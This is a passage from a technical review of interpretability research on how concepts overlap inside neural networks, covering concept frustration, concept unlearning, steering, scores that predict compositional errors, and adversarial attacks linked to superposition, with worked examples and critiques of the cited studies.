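*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts that arise when a list of concepts leaves something out. Its example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but descending towards the Earth's centre shortens both distances. Depth, which is not on the traveller's list, makes two concepts that seemed opposed change together.

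The formal definition compares two listed concepts, A and B, with an unlisted direction X, which comes from a sparse autoencoder. The three are *frustrated* if

sign of sim(A, B) ≠ sign of sim(A, X) × sim(B, X)

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.6 with each other, and each has a similarity of −0.4 with depth. The product of their similarities with depth is positive, 0.16, but their similarity with each other is negative, so the triple is frustrated. The score for a pair of listed concepts is the largest absolute value of this product among all the unlisted directions that frustrate the pair. If depth is the only such direction, the score here is 0.16.

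Here sim is not the ordinary cosine. Parisini and colleagues first train a small classifier on the activations to predict the outcome of interest. They then replace the dot product of two vectors u and v with

⟨u, v⟩ = average of p(1 − p) (g · u) (g · v)

where p is the classifier's probability for an input and g is the direction in which its score rises fastest. The product is large when moving along u and moving along v both change the score. The factor p(1 − p) gives most weight to uncertain cases, and the average covers only inputs near the decision boundary. Dividing by the lengths of u and v under this product gives a similarity between −1 and 1. For a single input, every similarity would be exactly 1 or −1 and no triple could be frustrated, so the measure depends on g varying between inputs.

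In 50 simulations of each world, the score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005). A version based on ordinary cosines did not reliably separate the two worlds (p = 0.12).

Parisini and colleagues generated 600 synthetic datasets to test whether frustration causes errors. They trained *concept bottleneck models*, which first estimate the listed concepts and then predict the outcome from those estimates alone. These models estimated the concepts and predicted the outcome less accurately when a hidden concept frustrated the listed ones than when it reinforced them or was unrelated to them. An ordinary classifier with access to the full activations did about equally well with frustration and with reinforcement. The hidden concept therefore conflicted with the human list but did not make the task itself harder.

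Frustration doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. For the synthetic data, Parisini and colleagues derived the best accuracy that anyone could achieve using only the listed concepts:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(S/N)

S is the variance in the outcome score that the listed concepts can predict, and N is the variance they can't. Suppose the outcome depends equally on two listed concepts and a hidden one, the listed concepts have a correlation of 0.5, and N is 1. If the hidden concept is unrelated to the listed ones, S is 3 and the accuracy is 83 per cent. If it has a covariance of 0.5 with both, S is 5.33 and the accuracy is 87 per cent. If its covariances are 0.5 and −0.5, the triple is frustrated, but S is 4 and the accuracy is 85 per cent, slightly higher than when the hidden concept is unrelated. Frustration lowers accuracy when the hidden concept mostly cancels the effect of the listed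 ones.

The evidence from real data is thinner. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, but both rose with intensity. The other was to tell gulls from terns, using white upperparts, gull-like shape and solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the frustration between the first two concepts fell when the model also learned the third. Each result had a p-value of 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Parisini and colleagues chose triples that they already knew had the right pattern of correlations, so the experiments don't show that the score can be used to discover an unknown concept.

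The sign rule can't distinguish contradiction from exclusion either. Red, green and blue exclude one another without contradiction, but their pairwise cosines are about −0.5, so a version of the rule based on ordinary cosines would classify them as frustrated. A person still has to judge whether the relations make sense.

### Readings that break a rule

A network might classify a sign as red and octagonal but not as a stop sign. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching for inputs that cause such contradictions. This short position paper describes a method and planned experiments but reports no results.

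They start with a network that recognises traffic signs and attach linear probes for "red" and "octagonal" to its inner layers, leaving its own weights unchanged. They then write down a rule:

red and octagonal → stop sign

Each reading is a number between 0 and 1, so they use *fuzzy logic*, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to such numbers. In one common version, "and" multiplies the values and "not a" is 1 − a. The degree to which an input breaks the rule is then

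violation = red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign)

If the three readings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the violation is 0.036. If a small change to the image reduces the last reading to 0.1 without affecting the others, the violation rises to 0.648. Because the formula is differentiable almost everywhere, standard attack algorithms can use its gradient with respect to the pixels to search for the smallest change that breaks the rule.

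An ordinary attack on "stop sign" might succeed by making the network stop detecting red. The readings would then be wrong, but they would not contradict the rule "red and octagonal → stop sign". To contradict it, the proposed attack has to lower "stop sign" while keeping "red" and "octagonal" high. The rule "not octagonal → not stop sign" can reveal a different fault, where the network still outputs "stop sign" although its probe no longer detects an octagon. An attack that only tries to change the final output would miss this fault.

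The regions for "red" and "octagonal" should overlap, and their overlap should lie inside the region for "stop sign". Any part of the overlap outside the "stop sign" region is a conflict if a realistic input can fall there. When two labels exclude each other, such as "dog" and "cat" for one animal, no input should fall in both regions.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the successful outputs for their attack are a subset of those for an ordinary attack. They hope this restriction will make the search more efficient and the resulting images more useful for retraining. However, a smaller set of successful outputs can also be harder to find, so the proof does not establish whether the search is more efficient.

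A violation can also come from the probe. If the probe for "red" picks up a property that the later layers don't use, its disagreement with the final answer doesn't reveal a contradiction in the network's own processing. Dankworth and Schwalbe acknowledge that retraining on the output could also make the attached probes unreliable. Before counting a violation as a conflict, researchers would need to check that the probes still work on the altered image and that the network uses what the probes measure.

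### Removing one concept and damaging its neighbours

Developers sometimes want an image generator to "unlearn" a concept, for instance to stop drawing horses but keep drawing donkeys. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) studies this in diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. After unlearning, the model can still draw a horse when the prompt mentions only a jockey at a racetrack, or it can stop drawing horses but also get worse at drawing donkeys.

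Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to overlap between concept regions. They choose one layer and one step of the process, and average the layer's activation over the image to get one vector per prompt. The region for "horse" is the set of vectors for all prompts that produce a picture of a horse. They widen every region by a radius ρ and define the *entanglement coefficient* κ as the share of the widened target region that other widened regions cover.

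Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a high-dimensional space, so Wang and colleagues estimate the overlap from 50 prompts for each concept. They calculate the fraction of the target's activations that lie within ρ of an activation from a related concept, where ρ is the median distance between two of the target's own activations. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, related concepts covered an estimated 89 per cent of the activations for dog, 82 per cent for bear, 81 per cent for horse, 77 per cent for cat and 27 per cent for castle. "Mare" alone covered 78 per cent of the horse activations.

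Their theorem gives a lower limit on the damage:

γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target, and γ is the average distance the edit moves the activations for other concepts. L caps how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move. With complete erasure, ε is 0 and the bound is κ/L. If L were 0.004, the bound would be 222 units for dog and 68 for castle.

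The argument is that erasing the horse concept requires moving every activation in the horse region by at least (1 − ε)/L, which also moves whatever else shares that region. The claim about what else moves needs a further assumption. Even if other concepts cover 81 per cent of the horse region, it doesn't follow that 81 per cent of prompts about other things fall inside it. The unedited model can also distinguish a horse prompt from a donkey prompt, so their activations are close but not identical, and an edit could in principle move one without moving the other. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

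Wang and colleagues tested thirteen unlearning methods on the five concepts. The table shows six of them. "Neighbours preserved" is measured relative to the unedited model.

| Method | Target absent when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
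| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method removed the named target more than 90 per cent of the time while preserving more than 80 per cent of its neighbours. TRUST, which was designed to limit damage to neighbours, came closest, removing the target 94.2 per cent of the time and preserving 76.4 per cent of its neighbours. But much of the damage is avoidable, because the methods differ widely. For example, SLD removed horses and other targets more often than STEREO did and preserved three times as many of their neighbours.

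The damage also increased with κ. STEREO preserved 32 per cent of castle's neighbours, 28 per cent of cat's, 15 per cent of horse's, 14 per cent of bear's and 2 per cent of dog's. It moved the neighbours' activations by about 76 units for castle and 257 for dog, roughly in proportion to κ. This comparison depends heavily on castle, because the other four concepts have similar values of κ.

Wang and colleagues therefore added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, and tested them with four methods. The trend was in the same direction but much weaker. On average, the methods preserved 65 per cent of the neighbours for the least entangled concept and 59 per cent for the most entangled. Estimates of κ also depend on when researchers measure it. Castle's κ was 0.27 halfway through the process and 0.77 at an earlier step, although the ranking of the five original concepts remained similar.

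In the newer model FLUX, Wang and colleagues could not estimate κ, but they found the same selective damage. Removing dog, cat or castle with one method left 36 to 41 per cent of neighbouring concepts intact, compared with at least 95 per cent of unrelated concepts. There is good evidence that removing a concept harms related concepts most, but it is less clear whether the harm grows in proportion to κ.

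### Do right angles guarantee independence?

Overlapping regions may lead to collateral damage, but concepts at right angles are not necessarily safe to change separately. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* infers from the small overlap between sentiment and political leaning that removing sentiment would leave most of the structure for political leaning intact. This inference is about geometry, and removing sentiment may still change the model's behaviour on political leaning.

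Readings along two directions can be statistically dependent even when the directions are exactly perpendicular. "Boat" and "water" could have perpendicular directions and still occur together in most photographs. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this using activations spread evenly over a sphere. The axes are perpendicular, but the squares of the coordinates must add up to 1, so if the first coordinate is close to 1, the second must be close to 0. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also found perpendicular directions that affected each other under intervention.

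In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the independence of several concepts at once. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the learned features responded to only one concept, so by the usual measures the autoencoders had separated the concepts well.

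Mueller and colleagues then steered the feature that best matched each value, such as "past tense" or "positive", and used probes in the final layer to measure the effect on every concept. They scored each feature by dividing its effect on the intended value by the sum of its effects on the other concepts' values. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Each sum covers seven to nine values, so a score of 0.25 means a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect.

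When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so these side effects did not come from features interacting. Suppose one feature raises the score for "positive" by 2 and for "past tense" by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 2. Each feature affects both concepts, but steering them together still raises the scores by 2.5 and 3, the sum of their separate effects.

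The study is a limited test of right angles because it uses the way features' effects add to infer that they are separate, without comparing their angles. Most of the steering was also extreme, at five times a feature's highest normal activation. Still, the study shows that features that look separate in the activations can fail to give separate control.

There is also evidence that right angles help. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derived a limit on the average error when someone changes one feature by an amount δ:

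average error ≤ C (N − 1) μ (kσ² + δ²)

N is the number of features, μ is the average squared cosine between two of them, k is the number active at once, and σ² is the variance of their strengths. C depends on how strongly the features affect the output. If all the features were at right angles, μ and the error would both be 0. But with ten times as many features as dimensions, (N − 1)μ cannot fall below 9, so training can reduce the error but not eliminate it.

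Miller and colleagues applied the idea to Gemma 2 2B. They trained an autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features, inserted it halfway through the model and adjusted the model around it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall. They then replaced the feature for "Mike" in a word problem with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer, 624. Across their tests, the penalty made such changes more isolated. First names are an easy case, since a name should not affect the arithmetic.

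The bound covers only the errors that overlapping directions cause when the model reads its features. It counts any effect of the intended feature on the output as correct. If a later layer responds to "formal" by adding "polite", steering towards "formal" will also make the text more polite, even if the two directions are exactly perpendicular.

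## Can the geometry predict which concept combinations a model gets wrong?

If overlaps between concepts cause errors, a map of the overlaps should predict which combinations a model will get wrong. Such a map would be useful because there are usually too many combinations to test. Testing every pair of 1,000 facts and 100 languages would require translating and running 100,000 questions, but a developer could record the facts and the languages separately. Two 2026 studies tested this, one on text and one on images. Both found that combinations with larger overlaps fail more often, but the relationship is much weaker for single questions than in the headline figures.

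### A score for combinations

Compressed sensing shows that a network could recover overlapping features from an activation if few of them are active, but training may not find a good way to do this. Lu, Zhang and colleagues therefore assume in *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) that the network recovers its features with slight errors and loses some information.

Suppose a later layer reads each feature with a vector that differs from the ideal one by a small vector of length η. This adds an error equal to the dot product of the small vector and the activation, so the error is at most η times the activation's length. If two feature vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c are both active at strength 1, they add up to an activation of length √(2 + 2c). That length is 1.48 when c is 0.1 and 1.79 when c is 0.6, so if η is 0.1, the added error is at most 0.15 and 0.18 respectively. Overlap makes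 a mistake more likely, but only modestly so by this argument alone.

Lu and colleagues also use a theorem for networks that read features nonlinearly. The more the active features overlap, the more dimensions the theorem requires to guarantee reliable recovery. A combination that falls outside the guarantee can still work.

They call their score *compositional interference*:

CI = (1/n) maxᵢ Σ |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)|

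For each of the n vectors in a combination, we add up its absolute cosines with the others. The score is the largest of these sums divided by n. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 scores 0.05, and a pair with a cosine of 0.6 scores 0.30. Lu and colleagues' derivation also includes each vector's cosine with itself, which is 1, in the sum. This would raise the two scores to 0.55 and 0.80 without changing their order.

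For three concepts with cosines of 0.6 (A and B), 0.1 (A and C) and 0.2 (B and C), the totals are 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C. The score is 0.8/3, or 0.27.

The method needs only a vector for each part. It doesn't need a particular input to alter or a wrong answer to aim for, as a gradient-based attack does.

### Subtracting what questions have in common

Those vectors, such as the activation for "author of *1984*", reflect the prompt's format and the kind of question as well as the intended concept. Two questions of the same kind can therefore look similar whatever they ask about. Lu and colleagues sort activations into clusters and subtract each cluster's average before computing cosines. They identified the clusters by looking at plots of the activations for their main language model and by using K-means for the others.

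Centring reverses the correlation between a question's score and a correct answer. On the two-hop questions described below, the correlation was −0.210 with centring and +0.178 without. Lu and colleagues explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose that accuracy on questions about books is 50 per cent at a cosine of 0.6 and 40 per cent at 0.7, while accuracy on questions about numbers is 20 per cent at 0.2 and 10 per cent at 0.3. Accuracy falls as the cosine rises within each group, but tends to rise with the cosine when the groups are pooled.

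A result that depends on how researchers group their data deserves some suspicion. This one deserves less because Lu and colleagues found the expected relationship within each pairing of clusters even without centring, and because the method also worked in the models where an algorithm chose the clusters.

### Artificial commands

The first test used SCAN, a benchmark of artificial commands such as "jump twice" that a model must translate into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions. They trained each on between 4 and 80 per cent of the distinct commands in the training set, keeping the total number of training examples the same. At 4 per cent coverage, the model with 8 dimensions translated 17 per cent of the test commands exactly, compared with 79 per cent for the model with 64 dimensions. At 80 per cent coverage, the figures were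 96 and 99.9 per cent.

Coverage also changed the geometry. At low coverage, the concept vectors clustered by role, with actions such as "jump" apart from modifiers such as "twice". They spread out more evenly at higher coverage.

Within each model, Lu and colleagues ranked the test commands from highest to lowest score and checked how close to the top the model's errors came. They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve. At each point down the ranking, precision is the share of commands so far that the model got wrong, and recall is the share of all its errors found so far. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores the model's overall failure rate, so the area is hard to interpret without knowing that rate.

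| Dimensions | Coverage | Failure rate (baseline) | Area | Correlation for single commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 0.297 | 0.459 | −0.283 |
| 64 | 4% | 0.209 | 0.319 | −0.219 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.532 | 0.572 | −0.121 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.043 | 0.146 | −0.176 |
| 32 | 16% | 0.017 | 0.026 | −0.045 |

The table shows five of the eleven models for which Lu and colleagues report areas, leaving out models that got nearly everything right or wrong. The ranking beat the baseline in all eleven, though sometimes only slightly. At 8 per cent coverage, the relationship was weakest in the model with 8 dimensions, although that model has the least room and should be affected most by crowding.

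The relationship generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, so it probably isn't just a result of longer commands containing more concepts and being harder. It was weaker for commands with only two concepts, where many errors came from confusing one modifier with another, such as answering "jump twice" with three jumps. The score misses these errors because it compares only the concepts in the command, and "jump twice" doesn't contain the number three.

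Lu and colleagues also tried to predict errors from how often the concepts appeared in training, alone or together. The interference score correlated more strongly with correctness in 11 of 13 models.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the geometry helps predict errors beyond what the training data explains. They trained models that differed only in their random seed, kept 75 of them, and compared how well each model's own ranking predicted its errors with how well the other 74 models' rankings did. If only the data mattered, a model's own ranking would on average come 38th from the bottom. It came 42nd, which chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.008), but it still beat only about 55 per cent of the other models' rankings. The geometry of another model trained on the same data predicted a model's errors nearly as well as its own geometry did.

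### Two-hop questions

A *two-hop* question requires combining two facts, as in "the birth year of the author of *1984*". Lu and colleagues assembled 26 sets of such questions, including unusual ones such as doubling an artist's year of birth. They kept a question only if the model could answer each step separately, so that missing knowledge would not count as a failure to combine facts.

They recorded the activation at the last token of each step, here "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell", and computed the score for the pair. These activations represent whole one-step questions rather than single concepts such as "author". Computing the score also requires knowing the intermediate answer, Orwell.

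Llama-3.2-3B, the main model, failed 78.4 per cent of the combined questions even though it got both parts right separately. When Lu and colleagues sorted the questions into bins by score, the correlation between a bin's score and its average accuracy was −0.855. The paper's appendix gives 0.885 for what seems to be the same comparison with the bins in the opposite order. Across individual questions, the correlation was only −0.210.

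Averaging explains the difference. Suppose that ten equal bins have accuracies of 37, 34, 31 and so on down to 10 per cent. These lie exactly on a line, so the binned correlation is −1. But in every bin the model gets some questions right and most wrong, so knowing a question's bin helps little in predicting whether the model will answer it correctly. The correlation between the bin number and a correct answer is only −0.20. Binned figures show that average accuracy follows the score closely, but they give almost no information about how well the score predicts a single case.

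| Model | Binned correlation | Correlation for single questions | Failure rate (baseline) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.855 | −0.210 | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.902 | −0.146 | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.914 | −0.207 | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The areas fit this reading. Llama's area is 0.873, but a random ranking would reach 0.784. The score therefore covers about two-fifths of the distance from a random ranking to a perfect one in Llama, and just under a quarter in the other two models. Without centring, Llama's area falls to 0.778, slightly worse than random.

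In OLMo and Qwen, accuracy dipped and recovered slightly within about the first 10 per cent of the ranking, so the questions with the very highest scores were not the hardest. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the most similar concepts may support each other instead of interfering.

### Facts in other languages

Lu and colleagues also treat a question in Spanish as a combination of a fact and a language. They rely on earlier evidence that models convert a foreign-language question into a language-independent form, retrieve the answer and then express it in the target language.

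They took each fact's vector from the English question. For each of ten languages, they recorded activations on 1,200 passages of web text and used SVD to find a subspace that covers 99 per cent of the variation. The score adds up the fact vector's absolute cosines with all the directions of the subspace and divides by the number of vectors. Nobody has to translate a question to compute it. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

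| Language | Failure rate (baseline) | Area | Correlation for single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.219 | 0.419 | −0.288 |
| Spanish | 0.326 | 0.509 | −0.261 |
| Russian | 0.331 | 0.495 | −0.125 |
| French | 0.349 | 0.494 | −0.126 |
| Hungarian | 0.541 | 0.659 | −0.186 |
| Chinese | 0.587 | 0.650 | −0.081 |
| Ukrainian | 0.600 | 0.667 | −0.181 |
| Japanese | 0.610 | 0.697 | −0.267 |
| Vietnamese | 0.628 | 0.715 | −0.191 |
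| Korean | 0.710 | 0.769 | −0.088 |

The score beat the baseline in every language, most clearly in Dutch, where its average precision was nearly twice that of a random search. Each comparison stays within one language, so the result doesn't just reflect the model being better at Dutch than Korean.

In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the score beat the baseline for 19 of the 20 model-language pairs, 18 of them significantly. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, with an area of 0.226 against a baseline of 0.237. Lu and colleagues suspect that Qwen, which had a lot of Chinese training data, retrieves some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with a language. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

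The language score is a sum of absolute cosines, so it depends on which perpendicular directions describe the subspace. If a fact has cosines of 0.6 and 0 with two directions, rotating the pair by 45 degrees within the same plane changes both cosines to about 0.42, and the sum rises from 0.6 to 0.85. The sum of squares would stay at 0.36. SVD always returns essentially the same directions for the same data, so the score is reproducible, but it isn't purely a measure of the angle between a fact and a language.

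It is also hard to tell how much of the result is about language. Famous facts probably appear in more languages in the training text, and they may have unusual activations. Lu and colleagues were able to check for frequency effects in SCAN because they had all the training data, but companies rarely publish what they train language models on. Ranking the Dutch questions using the Spanish subspace would be a partial control. If that worked equally well, the score would reflect something about the facts themselves.

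Predictions for whole topics were less reliable. Across sets of two-hop questions, the overlap between two subspaces correlated with accuracy at −0.61 in Llama, but the correlations in OLMo (−0.36) and Qwen (−0.25) could be due to chance. For topics within a language, such as national capitals in Japanese, the rank correlation was significant in five of the ten languages and slightly positive in Vietnamese.

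The method needs some combined tasks with known answers before it can rank combinations that nobody has run. Lu and colleagues chose the layer for each task by trying several on a development set of combined tasks, which for SCAN was 10 per cent of the test commands. They also used development data to choose the size of the language subspaces. The best layers were near the middle of Llama, but for two-hop questions in Qwen the best was layer 37 of 48. Using the score on a new model would therefore require some labelled combinations for that model.

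### A ring of hues

Savietto and colleagues looked for the same relationship in images, using centroid vectors and the three vision-language models from their steering tests.

The colour experiment used images of a single square in 100 hues, spaced evenly around the HSV colour wheel, which places red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. The 100 vectors formed a closed but uneven ring. The hues that people call "green" lay close together, although they cover a wide arc of the wheel. The pattern of similarities between hues was almost the same in the three models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. This ring has real inputs all the way round, unlike the ring of weekdays, where nothing natural seems to fall between Monday and Tuesday.

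Savietto and colleagues describe the ring with a similarity profile:

g(Δ) = v(h) · v(h + Δ)

Each profile gives the cosine between the vector for a hue h and the vector for the hue Δ degrees further around the hue circle. If the vectors lay on a flat circle, the cosine would equal cos Δ and fall steadily to −1 for the opposite hue. The measured profiles fell over the first 90 degrees, reached a minimum, and then rose again in ripples.

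A ring that bends through more than two dimensions produces such a shape. For example, adding a second circle, on which the hues go round twice, can give a profile of 0.6 cos Δ + 0.4 cos 2Δ. This falls from 1 at 0 degrees to about −0.51 at 112 degrees, then rises to −0.2 at 180, so opposite hues are more alike than hues a third of the wheel apart.

Savietto and colleagues see a trade-off in the smooth peak around each hue. It lets a model recognise crimson and scarlet as shades of one colour, but it also prevents different colours from all being at right angles to one another. They connect this trade-off with the "curse of generalization", a theory from psychology that representations which carry over easily to new cases also interfere with one another.

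### Searching for a purple heart

The main behavioural test was a visual search of the kind psychologists use with people. Each image contained up to about 40 coloured shapes, and the question was whether they included a target, such as a purple heart. Savietto and colleagues generated 4,752 images from six colours and six shapes, and included the target in half of the images. They varied the share of the other objects, the *distractors*, that had either the target's colour or its shape.

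Each of the 36 combinations already had a vector, computed from images with one object. Vectors for objects that shared a colour or a shape were more similar than vectors for objects that shared neither, as expected if each vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. For example, if the colour and shape vectors have equal length, and any two of the six colours or any two of the six shapes have a cosine of −0.2 after subtracting the mean, then a purple heart has a cosine of 0.4 with a purple star and −0.2 with a blue star.

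For each image, Savietto and colleagues took the highest cosine between the target and any distractor. They then sorted the images into bins by this number and computed the accuracy in each bin. The correlations were:

| Model | With the target in the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.97 | −0.69 |

Similar distractors made the models miss the target when it was there and report it when it wasn't. Psychologists call the second error an *illusory conjunction*, as when someone glimpses a purple star and a blue heart and remembers a purple heart.

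A purple star and a blue heart both add to the reading for "purple heart", which easily explains the false reports. The misses are more puzzling, because a higher reading should make a model more likely to answer yes. Attention may explain them. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) ran a similar search on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with some distractors that shared one feature with the target and others that shared none. Among the distractors, the model attended mainly to those that shared a feature.

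A small calculation shows how this could cause both errors. Suppose a model weights each object in proportion to e³ˢ, where s is the object's cosine similarity to the target, and uses the weighted average of these similarities as its evidence. With eight distractors, the averages are as follows.

| Eight distractors that share | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing with the target | 0.78 | −0.20 |
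| One feature with the target | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Distractors that share a feature with the target draw weight away from it, which lowers the evidence for the target when it is present. They also add evidence for it, which raises the average when it is absent. The gap between the two cases shrinks from 0.98 to 0.26, so random variation between images will cause both misses and false alarms at any threshold. Savietto and colleagues did not trace the models' actual circuits, so this is only one way a single overlap could produce opposite errors.

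Nearly every image contains just four kinds of object, however many copies it has. This mostly prevents images with more objects from being both harder and more likely to contain a close match.

A more serious problem is that the cosines depend mainly on whether two objects share a feature. Anyone could predict, without recording activations, that a purple star is more confusing than a green square when the target is a purple heart. A stricter test would compare images whose distractors share the same number of features with the target but have different cosines with it. The correlations are also computed over bins, as the −0.855 for two-hop questions was, so they don't show how well the cosine predicts a single answer.

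The objects were flat shapes on a white background, and the result may not carry over to photographs. When Savietto and colleagues tried to steer the perceived shape of objects in photographs, no method succeeded in more than 26 per cent of trials in any model, although steering colour often succeeded in more than 80 per cent.

### Judging similar colours

The colour similarity test is better because it analyses single trials and compares the vectors with a simpler predictor. The model is given 4 to 12 coloured squares labelled with letters and must pick the one closest to the colour in a second image.

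Savietto and colleagues measured confidence as the score the model gave its chosen letter minus the average score of the other letters. They measured the separation between colours in the same way, as the chosen colour's similarity to the query minus the average similarity of the others. If the chosen colour has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the query and the other two have 0.2 and 0.1, the separation is 0.75. If the others have 0.8 and 0.7, the separation is 0.15, and the model's confidence should be lower.

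| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with confidence, concept vectors | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with confidence, hue distance | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Model's choice predicted, concept vectors | 74.6% | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| Model's choice predicted, hue distance | 72.3% | 71.6% | 67.1% |

Concept vectors predicted a model's confidence clearly better than distance on the colour wheel did. They were hardly better at predicting which square the model would choose, and in InternVL they were slightly worse. The geometry therefore helps predict when a model is unsure, but adds little to predicting its answer.

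Hue distance is also a weak baseline, because equal steps on the HSV wheel don't look equally large to people. Greens in particular look alike over a wide arc. A colour scale based on human perception might close some of the gap.

### Does the overlap cause the errors?

Neither study changed the overlap between two concepts to see whether the errors changed. In SCAN, the geometry changed along with the training data or the model's size. Savietto and colleagues used steering to replace one concept with another, which did not change the angle between them. So a third factor, such as how well a model has learned the two concepts, could cause both the overlap and the errors.

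The closest work to the missing experiment uses a different measure. *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* (An and Du, 2026) measures how far a network departs from a consistent rule for building combinations out of parts. For example, the error is low if the step from "jump" to "jump twice" follows the same rule as the step from "walk" to "walk twice". In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), An and Du trained models to keep this error low for modifiers such as "twice". The error fell, and accuracy on new kinds of combination rose (p = 0.023). This is evidence that changing how a network represents combinations can change its mistakes, but it does not show that smaller angles between concepts cause mistakes. Unlike Lu and colleagues' score, the measure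 also needs activations for combinations.

Less overlap also may not always be better. In the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, two neighbouring features that are active together raise each other's readings by just enough to offset the negative bias, so both read exactly 1. Two features at right angles would read 0.69 under the same bias. The pentagon's features cancel each other only when they point in largely opposite directions. Lu and colleagues' score uses absolute values, so it counts helpful and harmful overlaps alike.

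The angles between concepts also do not determine how a network will respond to their sum. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors so that each made a language model perform a particular task, but adding both made it perform a third, unrelated task. Ordinary concept vectors are not trained to do this, so they may rarely behave this way. But a score based only on the cosines between the vectors could not predict it when they do.

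All the pretrained models in the two main studies have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models may combine facts more reliably, which would leave fewer errors to predict, and they may have more room to keep unrelated concepts apart. In Lu and colleagues' work on SCAN, the ranking provided little information once a model got nearly everything right, because so few failures remained.

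## Do adversarial attacks exploit overlapping concepts?

The false readings from overlapping features usually stay small in total on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can alter an input so that they add up. Suppose 100 features each have a cosine of 0.1 with a target feature that is absent from the input. If the altered input raises each of the 100 by 0.1, each adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the target's reading, and together they bring it to 1, as if the target were fully present. If the 100 changes had random signs, the typical total would be only √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

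Each feature in this example changes only slightly, but together the 100 changes of 0.1 form a vector of length 1, the same length as a change of 1 in the target alone. Overlap makes an attack of a given length stronger when the attacker changes the target and its neighbours together. With 100 such neighbours, the best change of length 1 raises the reading by √(1 + 100 × 0.01), or about 1.41. With 1,000, it raises the reading by about 3.3.

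Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples in this way. They tested a toy model by changing its inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's length. The damage from these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They noted that the idea could also explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate and easier to interpret. But they hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice, because other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

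### The best attack on a toy classifier

Stevinson and colleagues worked out what such an attack should look like in a network small enough to analyse. Its input is a list of numbers, each of which counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network computes

h = W_e x

z = W_d h

where h has fewer dimensions than there are classes and z holds one score per class. The score for class c is w_c · h, where w_c is a row of W_d. The researchers could recompute the correct answer after every change to the input. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not.

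Suppose the attacker wants the network to answer k instead of j. A change δ to the input changes h by W_e δ, so the lead of k over j changes by

(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The right-hand side is the dot product of δ with a fixed vector. For a given length of δ, it is largest when δ points the same way as that vector, so the best attack is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Each input i adds a multiple of its own vector v_i, a column of W_e, to the activation. Under the formula, the attacker therefore changes input i in proportion to v_i · (w_k − w_j). Only the evidence for j and k matters if the classes lie at right angles, but evidence for a third class can also help if they overlap.

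For example, suppose three classes share two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71) used for both writing and reading. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 1.41. The attack below approximately follows these proportions.

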